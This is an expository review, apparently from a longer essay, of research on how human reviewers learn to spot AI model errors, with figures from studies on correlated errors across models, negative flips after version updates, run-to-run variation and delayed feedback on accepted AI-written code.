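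Error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even if they differ, whereas CAPA, the measure that Goel and colleagues propose, counts different wrong answers as disagreement. CAPA also uses the probabilities that each model assigns to the options, so it distinguishes a confident choice from a near tie. Observed agreement is the sum of p₁(o) · p₂(o) over a question's options o, averaged over all questions. The calculation of chance agreement assumes that each model spreads its wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. As in error consistency, the score is observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance.

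Suppose the 100 questions have four options each, and the models choose the same wrong option on 3 of the 6 questions they both get wrong. If we treat each choice as certain, observed agreement falls to 89%, chance agreement is 0.81 + 0.01/3 = 81.3%, and CAPA is 0.41. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, use a simpler measure, how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Here that is 3 of 6, or 50%, compared with 33% by chance. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead divides by the number of questions that at least one model gets wrong, here 14, which gives 21%. It also runs each model five times on every question so that the comparison includes run-to-run variation.

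A task cue such as "involves time zones" carries over if the new version fails on the same tasks, even if it gives different wrong answers. Kim's measure leaves out every question that only one of the models gets wrong, so it cannot show whether the models fail on the same tasks. It is relevant to whether a reviewer will recognise a repeated mistake, such as a meeting that is off by exactly one hour.

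### What the comparisons found

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions to compare each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, the kind most reviewers deal with.

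Kim and colleagues found the same trend in more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more, by 2 to 7 percentage points, and accurate models agreed more even when they had different makers and designs. The pair closest to an old version and its successor was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.2 90B Vision, which gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. But the second model builds on a related language model, so nearly identical errors are expected. A newly trained successor might differ much more.

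More recent papers find similar overlaps in other material. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates instead of multiple-choice questions. The models' average errors on each question correlated at 0.83, or about 0.65 after the researchers limited the influence of extreme questions. An audit of the answers suggested that faulty answer keys were not the main cause.

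*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) seems to contradict the trend, but it is poor evidence against it. The paper tested 12 models on commonsense questions with hidden traps, such as a missing prerequisite. The pairs that failed together most often were among the weaker models, while Claude Opus 4.7 appeared in all five of the least similar pairs. However, the paper measures similarity only by how often both models fail, and weak models fail together more often by chance alone. Error consistency and CAPA remove this effect.

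### Shared flaws or hard questions

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise a more serious objection to the research on shared mistakes. They argue that the baselines in the two 2025 papers ignore the fact that models may fail the same questions because those questions are hard, just as two students who have never met may both fail the hardest questions in an exam. Nikhil Garg also co-wrote the paper by Kim and colleagues. They reanalysed leaderboard data with a statistical model from educational testing, which gives each language model an ability and each question a difficulty. Once they allowed for difficulty, much of the excess agreement vanished, and for some pairs it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

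That does not settle the matter, because the difficulty of each question is estimated from the same answers. If every model in the data shares a flaw, the questions that expose it will look hard. Jo and colleagues show this by fitting their model to OpenAI's systems alone. These systems presumably have much in common, but the correlation between them fell to the level of noise and reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models. They conclude they cannot tell which explanation is right. Goel and colleagues had checked for difficulty in a simpler way and found only slightly more similarity on harder questions.

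This dispute matters less to a reviewer than to the researchers. If time-zone questions are hard for any language model, her distrust of a model's answers to them carries over, whether or not the models share a particular flaw. A cue based on difficulty may even last longer, since it would still work if she switched to another company's model. If a better model gets some of the hard questions right and adds no new errors elsewhere, she only makes some unnecessary checks, as a player does after a compatible update.

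The reviewer does need some visible sign of which tasks are hard. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* tested whether one possible sign, the naturalness of a question's phrasing, was related to difficulty and found practically no relation (a correlation of −0.06). Models can share many errors even when a reviewer wouldn't notice anything those errors have in common.

### Shared errors and lasting errors

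Even a perfect measure of similarity between today's models would not show that their errors persist. Suppose two companies' models each fail on 10 of 100 questions this year and share 6 of those failures. Next year both companies release new models, which again fail on 10 questions each and share 6 failures, but on entirely different questions. Error consistency is 0.56 in both years, even though the cues reviewers learned in the first year are useless in the second. This could happen if the whole industry adopted a new training method at about the same time, removing old faults and introducing new ones.

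Goel and colleagues' study is particularly far from a test of updates because it compared models of similar accuracy from different developers, whereas an update replaces a model with one from the same developer that is usually more accurate. The finding that accurate models make similar errors suggests that a reviewer could switch between two leading products without much loss, but it doesn't show whether either product still fails where its predecessor did.

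Studies that follow one family of models over time give the view some support. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes an automated search for a model's weaknesses, which groups related failures into clusters. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2, the error rate on its tests fell from 75% to 29%, and the number of clusters fell from 16 to 5. Later versions resolved some weaknesses, but others persisted. A reviewer who had learned the old clusters would have been over-cautious with GPT-5.2, though some of her cues would still have worked. The comparison is coarse, because a cluster can persist while the answers to many of its test items change from wrong to right or back.

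*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines cases in which a model answers a science problem by a shortcut instead of sound reasoning. Successive GPT and Gemini models took fewer shortcuts, but still took them in 13% to 37% of cases. Claude Opus models improved up to version 4.7, but version 4.8 took more shortcuts and scored lower. Suspicion of shortcuts was justified throughout, although a reviewer who became less suspicious after several good releases would have done so too soon.

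Sometimes the kind of error changes between versions. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) tested language models on finding faults in software requirements. GPT-5 found more of the real faults than GPT-4o, but its median false-alarm rate was 24%, compared with 15% for GPT-4o. A reviewer who had learned to trust GPT-4o's warnings and worry about the faults it missed would also have to question GPT-5's warnings.

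Output cues that depend on style may be even less stable. *The One-Word Census* (2026) measured how far the one-word answers of 105 models departed from the usual choices. Within the main model families, newer releases tended to be more conventional. Claude followed this trend until Opus 4.5, which had the lowest score of all (1.00), and the next versions stayed close to that score. The fifth generation was less conventional, with Opus 5 at 1.67 and Sonnet 5.5 at 1.98. The questions were matters of taste with no wrong answers, but someone who had learned the habits of several successive Claude models would have found the fifth generation less familiar.

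### Malformed hands

AI-made images offer another test, because many people have learned a cue for them and the generators have changed repeatedly. In March 2023, fake photographs of Pope Francis in a designer puffer jacket and of Donald Trump's arrest spread on social media. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) note in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* that these pictures had distorted hands and faces, implausible grips and shadows that did not match the objects casting them. Like the word "testament" in AI-written text, these features are cues to where an image came from, but they are closer to error cues because a hand with six fingers is itself a mistake.

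Kamali and colleagues showed 149 real photographs and 450 AI-made images to more than 50,000 people. The images came from Midjourney versions 5 and 6, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. All of these are diffusion models, currently a common type of image generator. The researchers sorted the giveaways into five kinds:

- impossible anatomy
- stylistic artifacts such as plastic-looking skin
- objects that could not work
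- violations of physics
- scenes that would be unlikely in the culture they show

An earlier list for older diffusion models already included distorted bodies and violations of physics, so these broad categories of cues carried over. But the team made over 3,000 images and kept only those that did not look fake at first glance, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often each generator still gets hands wrong. The study also did not follow viewers from one generation of images to the next.

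People still look at hands. Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Images*, asked 100 people to mark signs of AI in 52 images from several generators, including DALL-E 2, Midjourney 5 and 6, and the newer Flux.1. When participants marked a person, they mostly chose the face or hands. But they knew every image was fake, and the study included no real photographs for comparison, so its results can't show whether the marked features would have separated fakes from real pictures.

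An example with invented numbers shows how such a cue ages. Suppose half of all fakes from an old generator have visibly bad hands, as do 2% of real photographs (because of blur or an odd angle), and that a viewer sees equal numbers of fakes and real photographs. A picture with bad hands is then fake 96% of the time, and one with good hands 34% of the time. If a new generator gets hands wrong in only 10% of its images, bad hands are still a sound reason for suspicion, because a picture with them is fake 83% of the time. But a picture with good hands is now fake 48% of the time, so good hands are almost no evidence that it is real. A viewer who believes a picture because each hand has five fingers is making much the same mistake as Annotator 3.

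A change in the underlying technology can do more damage to learned cues. Before diffusion models, many fake faces came from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which create images differently. According to Kamali and colleagues, software trained to detect GAN images tends to fail on diffusion images. It had learned cues such as inconsistent head poses, the positions of facial features, and statistical patterns invisible to the eye. People may adapt better because they can also judge whether a scene makes sense. Four of the five readers in Russell and colleagues' study coped with their first reasoning model. But their daily work had taught them what AI writing looks like, and a reviewer who wants to learn where a model goes wrong cannot count on having work that teaches this.

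## The view that reviewers could not learn the cues even if versions stood still

How an update affects a reviewer's cues matters only if she has learned some. There are reasons to think that she mostly hasn't, and that updates are not the cause. She seldom finds out which of the outputs she accepted were wrong. The same request may succeed one day and fail the next. She may also be unable to tell a strong model from a weak one, even after working with both. If these obstacles are serious enough, Kahneman and Klein's conditions fail even without updates, and reviewers who worked with one model for ten years would be hardly better at spotting its errors than they were at the start.

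### Errors that stay silent

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) analyses failures in a personal assistant that has run continuously since March 2026. The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing an evening digest, and sends the results to its owner by chat message. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 failures that gave no usable warning. They went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and the system's 4,286 automated tests kept passing during most of them. In about 70% of cases, the problem was discovered by a person reading the output as an ordinary user, who noticed, for example, that a digest seemed shallow or that an expected analysis never came.

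In one incident, an encoding fault filled a store of notes with error messages. The language model that was supposed to find themes in the notes wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, and the assistant delivered it as a routine report. In another, a weekly review job's call to the model failed, but the job sent out leftover headings in place of a review and recorded the run as a success. The output looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks.

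If the reader discovers errors mainly through her own suspicion, her feedback is circular. She finds the errors that already look wrong to her, and these confirm the cues she has. She learns nothing from the errors that look fine, because she doesn't find out about them.

Even when feedback arrives, it may contain little information. When the evening digest failed two days in a row, the alert showed only a generic gateway error. A backup provider's free quota had run out, but three layers of software had each dropped part of the explanation. Someone who received that alert would learn that the digest had failed, but nothing that would help them predict the next failure.

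Wu's collection leaves out every failure that the tests caught, so it can't show how common silent failures are or how useful the tests were. It also leaves out any failure that nobody has noticed yet, so the true delays may be longer. It covers one system with one human operator, and many of the incidents were ordinary software faults. In the 60-day case, for instance, the operating system had been blocking a backup. Such faults still matter to a reviewer, who sees only the combined result of model and software.

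### What happens to code after a reviewer accepts it

Public code repositories allow researchers to follow accepted AI work on a larger scale. The initial decision is often quick. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' fixes for performance problems. The median time to acceptance was 1.2 hours, and 49% of the accepted fixes were merged within an hour. Rejections took longer, but 37% came within a day and without any explanation from a human, so colleagues could not learn from them what was wrong with the fixes.

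Errors can take much longer to surface. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, examined about 302,600 changes written with five AI coding tools. They ran automated code checkers before and after each change to find the problems it introduced, then looked for them in the latest version of the project. Two of their examples are plain errors that crash the program when it reaches them. In one project, an agent used a variable it had never defined, and the maintainer fixed it 42 days later. In another, a missing constant lasted more than three weeks. Other problems disappeared within hours or a day.

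Of all the problems, 22.7% were still there. The share was 21.3% for problems less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old, which suggests that developers fix many problems early and leave the rest. Most of these problems (89.3%) were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain but may never cause a visible failure. The most common was the overly broad error handler that *AIRA* describes. A reviewer who accepts one may wait years for an incident that shows her why it mattered, or may never see one.

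Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed individual lines of code in 182 projects. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the lines written by agents and 2.7% of those written by people. Fixes came fastest in the first few weeks, so some feedback does exist while the review is still fairly fresh. But close to half of the bug fixes to agents' lines were themselves the work of agents. The original reviewer may never hear about such a repair. (A developer may well have directed it, since the study counts a change as an agent's if the agent is listed as co-author, but that developer need not be the one who reviewed the faulty code.)

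Late feedback can also distort a cue, because some kinds of error surface sooner than others. Take the programmer whose agent got 10 of 50 time-zone changes wrong and 5 of 150 others. Suppose that four of the five other errors crash the program within a month, while only two of the ten time-zone errors show up that soon and the rest appear when the clocks change. After a month, she knows of errors in 4% of the time-zone changes and 2.7% of the others. Time-zone changes are actually six times as likely to be wrong, but to her they seem only 1.5 times as likely, and she could reasonably stop using the cue.

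*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) gives limited support to the idea that a reviewer could manage without feedback by looking for signs of trouble during review. It found that 4.5% of the agent changes that developers accepted needed a verified fix within 30 days, 1.62 times the rate for human changes. The information recorded at acceptance differed only slightly between changes that later needed a fix and those that did not. The paper also cites a statistical model that uses the code itself to predict which changes developers will later modify. Given one change that was later modified and one that was not, the model would rank them correctly about 67% of the time, against 50% for guessing. So the code does contain some cues, but this model found only weak ones, and later modification is an imprecise measure of error.

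Much of this delay is avoidable. The automated checkers that Liu and colleagues ran can find an undefined variable before a user hits the error. Errors of judgement, such as a wrong assumption about a customer's time zone, are harder to detect early.

### Answers that change when nothing important has

Even a reviewer who learned the outcome of every case would have difficulty learning the cues if the system's errors changed from day to day. Errors can change because of prompt sensitivity, in which different wording or examples change a model's answers to the same task, or run-to-run variation, in which the answer to an identical prompt changes. A reviewer who sees a task fail today after it succeeded last week can't tell which of the two caused the failure.

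Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*. (This is a different team from the one that studied correlated errors.) They asked 19 models that accept images to judge whether each of 198 portraits was a real photograph or AI-generated. Each prompt began with four correctly labelled example portraits. The team ran the test six times, changing the examples but not the instructions. On average, a model changed its answer at least once on 25.7% of the portraits, with rates ranging from 11.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 36.7% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

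The researchers reran the original prompt on four of the models to see how much of this was run-to-run variation. The table compares how many answers differed between two runs.

| Model | Same prompt repeated | Different examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.1% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.6% | 14.4% |

These percentages are lower than 25.7% partly because an answer has fewer chances to change across two runs than across six. The repeat was also run 15 days after the original, so the first column includes the effect of any changes the providers made in between. Both columns contain run-to-run variation, and only the amount by which the second exceeds the first is due to the examples.

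Someone who reviews Sonnet 4.6's judgements can remove most of the instability by always using the same examples. This would help very little with GPT-5.5, because most of the changes in its judgements happen even when the examples stay the same.

However, she could run GPT-5.5 twice and compare the answers. The task has only two possible answers, so when the runs disagree, one of them is wrong. If the model was about equally accurate both times, its published scores imply that a given answer was wrong about half the time when the runs disagreed and about 12% of the time when they agreed. Disagreement is therefore a fairly good cue that exists only because the model is unstable, though it misses errors that the model repeats.

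Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the reported prompt sensitivity to the way researchers score answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, they tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 wordings of the instructions. One common way to score multiple-choice questions is to compare the probabilities a model assigns to the options, ignoring what it would actually write. Scored this way, Google's Gemma-2 got between 25% and 90% of a set of school science questions right, depending on the wording, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another language model judged whether the written answers meant the same as the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to half a percentage point.

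A reviewer also reads for meaning, so she should expect smaller swings than the older scoring methods suggested. But individual answers can change even when overall accuracy is steady. Human raters checked 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 wordings, with one model per benchmark. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. For the other 27%, the model was right under some wordings and wrong under others, and this share rose to 48% on the hardest science questions.

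So a reviewer's general sense of how often a model is right may stay accurate across wordings, but her memory of one failure is a poor guide to whether that task will fail again. GPT-5.5's accuracy on the portraits ranged from 72.3% to 89.0% with different examples. Scoring can't explain these results either, since nearly every response was a plain "real" or "AI".

### Whether reviewers can see the difference

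A reviewer might also fail to learn because good and bad systems feel much the same to her. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE*, describe a tool that helps people follow and correct an AI agent doing data analysis. To test it, they gave 15 people two tasks each, such as predicting which customers would leave a telephone company. Each person used Claude Haiku 4.5 for one task and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 for the other, without knowing which was which. The researchers found no evidence that participants could reliably tell which model they had, although Haiku set off 27% more automatic warnings about suspicious steps.

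This is weak evidence that people cannot perceive the difference. The paper reports no statistical test of this, and 15 people doing two tasks each would reveal only a large effect. Participants also had little reason to think Haiku was worse, since they successfully completed 13 of 15 tasks with Haiku and 10 of 15 with Opus, going by the individual results in the paper. Practice may explain the higher success rate with Haiku, because 12 of the 15 participants used Opus first.

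A reviewer does not need to recognise the model if its faults are familiar. The same kinds of mistake came up across all the tasks. More than half the warnings (56%) concerned the agent's unchecked assumptions about what the data columns meant. A reviewer who had learned to look for that mistake would have a useful cue with either model.

More worryingly, participants did little about the agent's most common kind of mistake even when the software pointed it out. Warnings that called for knowledge of the data, including those about the meaning of columns, led to two revisions and one question. Warnings about how the agent had tested its predictions, which usually came with an obvious fix, led to seven revisions.

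Correcting a system may distort a person's view of it. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments in which people gave an AI system feedback. When the task had a right answer, giving feedback lowered their trust and made them judge the system less accurate, whether or not it had improved in response. Reviewers spend their days correcting AI output, so they may be slow to notice when it contains fewer errors.

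The wording of an answer gives reviewers only limited help. The models in the portrait study gave a reason for each verdict, and Kim and colleagues checked whether the reasons predicted accuracy. When a model mentioned overly smooth skin, it was 24.4 percentage points more accurate than usual on AI-generated portraits but 77.6 points less accurate on real ones. The phrase mostly restated the verdict, because models tended to call the skin too smooth when they judged a portrait to be AI-generated. It still carried some information, since "AI" verdicts that cited smoothness were right 12.2 points more often than other "AI" verdicts. The models almost never expressed doubt, so doubtful wording was no use as a cue. Their numerical confidence was more informative in the newest models, but even there it averaged at most about 12 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

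### How much noise a cue can survive

The main reply to this view is that unstable behaviour reduces a cue's validity but does not eliminate it, as in Kahneman and Klein's example of poker.

A simple calculation shows how much is lost. Suppose that a perfectly repeatable agent fails on a share p of some kind of task, and that random variation then reverses a share f of its results, turning right into wrong or wrong into right. The new error rate is

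p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f = f + p(1 − 2f).

The difference between two error rates therefore shrinks to 1 − 2f times its original size. If f is 10%, the 20% error rate for time-zone changes becomes 26%, and the 3.3% rate for the others becomes 12.7%. The first rate is then about twice the second, instead of six times. A reviewer who checks only the time-zone changes would catch 13 of 32 errors at best, compared with 10 of 15 before. That is a considerable loss, but the cue would become useless only if f reached 50%, when both groups would have the same error rate.

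The errors in the portrait study follow some patterns despite this kind of noise. GPT-5.5 changed 9.1% of its answers when the researchers repeated the prompt, yet it missed 28.8% of the portraits made by ChatGPT-4o and only 13.6% of those made by Google's Imagen 3. The ChatGPT-4o portraits were also harder for most of the other models and for people. A reviewer would not normally know which generator had made a picture, so she couldn't use the generator as a cue.

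However, she could use the verdict itself as a cue. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 96.2% of the AI-generated portraits but only 31.8% of the real photographs, because it called most of the pictures AI. If half the pictures she sees are real, its "AI" verdicts are wrong 41% of the time and its "real" verdicts 11% of the time. This cue is very simple, but she would discover it only if somebody told her which pictures were real.

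People can also fail to learn a cue that remains informative despite noise. In the box-sorting game, players made no progress once Marvin also failed on some boxes outside the rule, even though the cue remained strong. The incentives were weak, but the result is still a reason not to assume that people can learn every statistical regularity. On present evidence, however, missing feedback is the more serious obstacle, because it can prevent people from learning even about a system that behaves quite consistently.

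### An experiment on a frozen system

To settle this, researchers would have to watch the same reviewers learn about an unchanging system, with and without feedback. The experiments by Jones and colleagues, which used one fixed version of GPT-4.5, come closest. People learned to tell a reliable adviser from an unreliable one only when they saw the correct answers, but then they learned quickly. When the unreliable model disagreed with them, it persuaded them 56% of the time in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. For the fifth, the researchers chose a question on which the participant had been very unsure, and the unreliable model persuaded them 61% of the time. Participants still said afterwards that it had often been wrong, so knowing that an adviser is unreliable evidently does not protect people who have no confident answer of their own.

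The design probably exaggerates how badly an expert would do without feedback. For the first four conversations, the researchers picked two questions that the participant had answered confidently and correctly, and two answered confidently but wrongly. Both the reliable and the unreliable model therefore agreed with each participant twice and disagreed twice, so nobody could have told them apart by comparing their advice with what they already believed. A programmer's confident beliefs about code are right more than half the time, so when an agent contradicts them, she has some evidence that it is wrong, even if nobody marks her work. The researchers also instructed the model to make its errors, so participants had no natural pattern of weak spots to discover.

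A better test would use the real errors of a pinned model version, one that stays the same after newer ones come out, and keep the scaffold and prompts fixed. The researchers would first run every task several times to find which cues are valid and how well a reviewer who knew them all could do. Each reviewer would then work on two kinds of task, say date handling and access permissions. Half the reviewers would learn the outcome of every date-handling decision but of no access-permission decision, and the other half would learn the reverse. The researchers would measure learning by how much more often reviewers came to check outputs with a valid cue than outputs without one.

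If reviewers learned only with feedback, freezing the version would do little for those who normally get none. If they failed to learn even with feedback, the cues would be too noisy or too hard to see, and better reporting of errors would not be enough. If they learned without feedback, by noticing mistakes themselves, the view that reviewers cannot learn would be wrong, at least for experts. The researchers could then replace the model and test whether the cues reviewers had learned still worked.

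## How much of the error pattern changes when a model is updated

A new version of a model may often fail on tasks that its predecessor handled well, or it may fail mostly on the tasks its predecessor also failed. To find out which happens, researchers give both versions the same tasks and compare the results task by task.

### Why a small flip rate can matter

Suppose an old version of a model gets 900 of 1,000 tasks right, and the new version gets 930 right but fails 45 of the original 900. Those 45 tasks are negative flips. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) defines the negative flip rate as a share of the tasks the old version got right, which is 5% in this example. As a share of all 1,000 tasks, the rate is 4.5%.

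The old version made 100 errors and the new version makes 70, but 45 of those 70 (64%) are on tasks where a reviewer had seen the old version succeed. If she had checked only a list of the tasks the old version failed on, she would have caught all 100 of its errors. With the same list, she now catches 25 errors and misses 45.

The list still helps predict errors. The new version fails on 25% of the listed tasks and 5% of the others, so a listed task is five times as likely to go wrong. But there are nine times as many unlisted tasks, so they now account for most of the errors.

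A flip rate is hard to interpret without the new version's overall error rate. If the two versions' errors were unrelated, the new version would fail on 7% of the tasks the old one got right, the same as its overall error rate. The flip rate of 5% is not far below that, so this update kept fairly little of the old error pattern. If a model failed on half of all tasks, unrelated errors would give a flip rate of 50%, and a rate of 5% would mean that few of its errors were new.

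### Two updates, with ten answers to each question

Researchers usually count negative flips from a single answer per version, as in the work on MUSCLE, a training method meant to reduce such flips. Run-to-run variation can then be mistaken for an effect of the update. To avoid this, Cacioli (2026) asked each model every question ten times in *Beyond the Mean*. The 2,000 questions came from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice exams, with 500 each in physics, law, psychology and economics. The study compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, using models small enough to run on one graphics card.

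Cacioli borrowed the reliable change index from clinical psychology, where it helps to show whether a patient has really improved or has only scored a little differently on a second test. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of right answers that the old and new versions gave to a question, the index is

RCI = (p₂ − p₁) / S_diff, with S_diff = √(SEM₁² + SEM₂²).

SEM, a model's measurement error, is the spread of its scores across questions multiplied by √(1 − r), where r is the reliability of the scores. Cacioli estimated r by repeatedly splitting each model's ten answers at random into two halves and checking how well the halves agreed. An index above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a reliable change, because noise alone should produce a value that extreme only 5% of the time.

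| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
| Questions with no reliable change | 79% | 72% |
| Reliably better | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Reliably worse | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| Subject that lost ground | Physics | Law |

Results on most questions did not reliably change, which favours the view that cues carry over, but many of these were questions on which neither version's results ever varied. Such questions made up 52% of the total in the Llama pair and 67% in the Qwen pair. The reliable changes went in both directions. Qwen 3 did reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254, and the typical changed question gained or lost nine right answers out of ten. The old Qwen got about 900 questions right in an average run, so the 254 losses correspond to a flip rate of roughly 28%.

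The losses depended partly on the subject. Llama 3.1 gained in economics, law and psychology, but in physics only 66 questions improved for every 100 that got worse. Qwen 3 gained in physics but lost in law, where 80 questions improved for every 100 that got worse. A reviewer can see that a question is about physics, so this comes close to showing a change in a task cue. However, the validity of that cue depends on each version's error rates in physics and in the other subjects, which can't be calculated from the ratio of gains to losses alone.

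The two updates also affected largely different questions. Across the 431 questions where change could be measured in both families, the changes correlated at only 0.11, so knowing how the update changed Llama's results would have been almost no help in predicting how the other update changed Qwen's. This is compatible with the research on shared mistakes, because the correlation excludes questions that either family always got wrong.

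### How far to trust the counts

Cacioli's models have only seven or eight billion parameters, and frontier models may behave differently. The Llama figures are also inconsistent. The 79% is based on 426 changed questions, but percentages elsewhere in the paper imply 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations, or 591 changes. That would mean only about 70% of the questions stayed the same.

The index also too often classifies questions as changed when a model gets them right only some of the time. Cacioli used one value of S_diff for all questions in a pair, and the many questions with constant results lower that value. At the reported values, a difference of two right answers out of ten counts as reliable. But if both versions have an even chance of getting a question right, their scores will differ by at least two in about half of all comparisons by luck. A difference of five or more would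 arise by luck only about 4% of the time, so the larger changes are more trustworthy.

Regression toward the mean also affects the results. A question answered correctly ten times out of ten can only stay there or get worse, and some questions score that high partly by luck. In one part of the Llama analysis, the old version had been right at least 80% of the time on 187 questions. Of these, 105 got reliably worse and none got reliably better. These figures make the old version's successes look more fragile than they were, because Cacioli had already excluded the questions that stayed at ten out of ten. Regression toward the mean does not explain why one model family got worse in physics and the other in law.

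Cacioli also shuffled the version labels 1,000 times to see how many changes chance could produce. Qwen's 254 deteriorations fell within the resulting range, which had an upper limit of 299. But randomly dividing Qwen's 560 changed questions into better and worse would give about the same limit. The test is therefore probably little evidence of whether the questions changed, and shows only that deteriorations were not unusually common among the changes.

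Comparing a single answer from each version was less accurate. In the Llama pair, this method flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of them (25%) had no reliable change. It also missed 179 of the 425 questions (42%) that the index counted as changed.

### Whether anything predicts a flip

An update would do less harm if there were signals showing which tasks were about to change between success and failure. Sheng and Lu looked for such signals in five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, using six benchmarks. Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons, but every update also made the model fail some tasks it had previously got right.

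They scored each signal by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen task that flipped as riskier than a randomly chosen task that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The tasks that flip may be those the old version only just got right. If so, a reviewer who knew which tasks were borderline would have some warning. Sheng and Lu tested this by treating a task as at risk when the old version had low confidence, meaning it gave its own answer a low probability. The table gives the range across the five updates.

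| Benchmark | Negative flip rate | AUROC of the old version's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 25–29% | 0.74–0.84 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29–47% | 0.65–0.75 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3–24% | 0.54–0.68 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 5–55% | 0.55–0.70 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 10–25% | 0.44–0.64 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 10–14% | 0.48–0.70 |

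On exam questions, the old version's uncertainty predicted flips fairly well. On code, it ranged from moderately useful to slightly worse than guessing, although HumanEval had only 10 to 17 flips per update, too few for a precise figure. In a sixth pair, Llama 2 to Llama 3, the relationship reversed on MMLU-Pro (0.30), with the old version tending to be more confident about the questions that flipped. Sheng and Lu treat this pair as a boundary case because the new model was so much stronger.

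Guessing inflates some of these flip rates. The old versions got only about 30% of the GPQA questions right, and random guessing would get 25%. If a model was right by luck and its successor is wrong, the reviewer has lost nothing they could have relied on. The update from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 on GSM8K is closer to the 1,000-task example, since both versions got more than 90% right. Its flip rate was 2.6%, which would mean 23 new errors in the example instead of 45, still a third of the total.

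The new version's confidence predicted flips better on MMLU-Pro. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.85 among questions that the old version had got right, but 0.59 to 0.63 among all questions. The AUROC was lower on the full set because low confidence is a sign of any error, and many of the low-confidence questions there are ones that both versions got wrong, which are not flips. This matters to a reviewer who already knows the old version's weak spots and wants to find the new ones, but hardly matters to one who wants to catch every error.

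For harder mathematics and code, comparing the two versions helped more often. One signal from this comparison is how much more probable the new version's answer is under the new version than under the old one. No signal was best for every task and update, and combining several rarely improved on the best one.

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of tasks back to the old version. The results depended on the signal and the update:

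- On GSM8K, after the update from Qwen 2 to 2.5, the new version's confidence picked out 18 of 45 flips. A signal comparing the versions picked out 12.
- On MBPP, after the update from Llama 3 to 3.1, a comparison signal picked out 8 of 26 flips, but accuracy did not improve. The old version failed on about as many other tasks that the new one would have got right.
- On HumanEval, after the update from Gemma 1.1 to 2, a comparison signal picked out 5 of 17 flips, and confidence picked out none. The net gain was 1.8 percentage points, or three tasks.

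Sheng and Lu chose the signals for this trial after seeing the results, so a company setting up such a system in advance might do worse. Software has to read these signals from inside the models, and providers that offer a model only as an online service do not expose most of them. The study therefore shows that flips are hard to predict even with access to the models' internals, but it did not test whether people could predict them from the request or the look of the answer.

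### Recent models and coding agents

The newest model in either study dates from April 2025. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) provides more recent evidence. It compares language models' grades with human grades of how relevant a passage is to a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. The prompts stayed fixed and only the model changed.

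Some updates changed the error pattern a great deal. When GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o mini, 28.0% of the grades went from right to wrong under the simpler of two prompts. Yu and colleagues describe this as a share of the grades that the old model had got right, but it must be a share of all grades. The old model had matched the human grade 56% to 60% of the time, so losing 28% of those matches would have lowered the match rate by at most 17 percentage points, and it fell by 20 to 22. GPT-5 mini therefore got wrong about half of the grades that GPT-4o mini had got right, and these new errors made up about 45% of all its errors.

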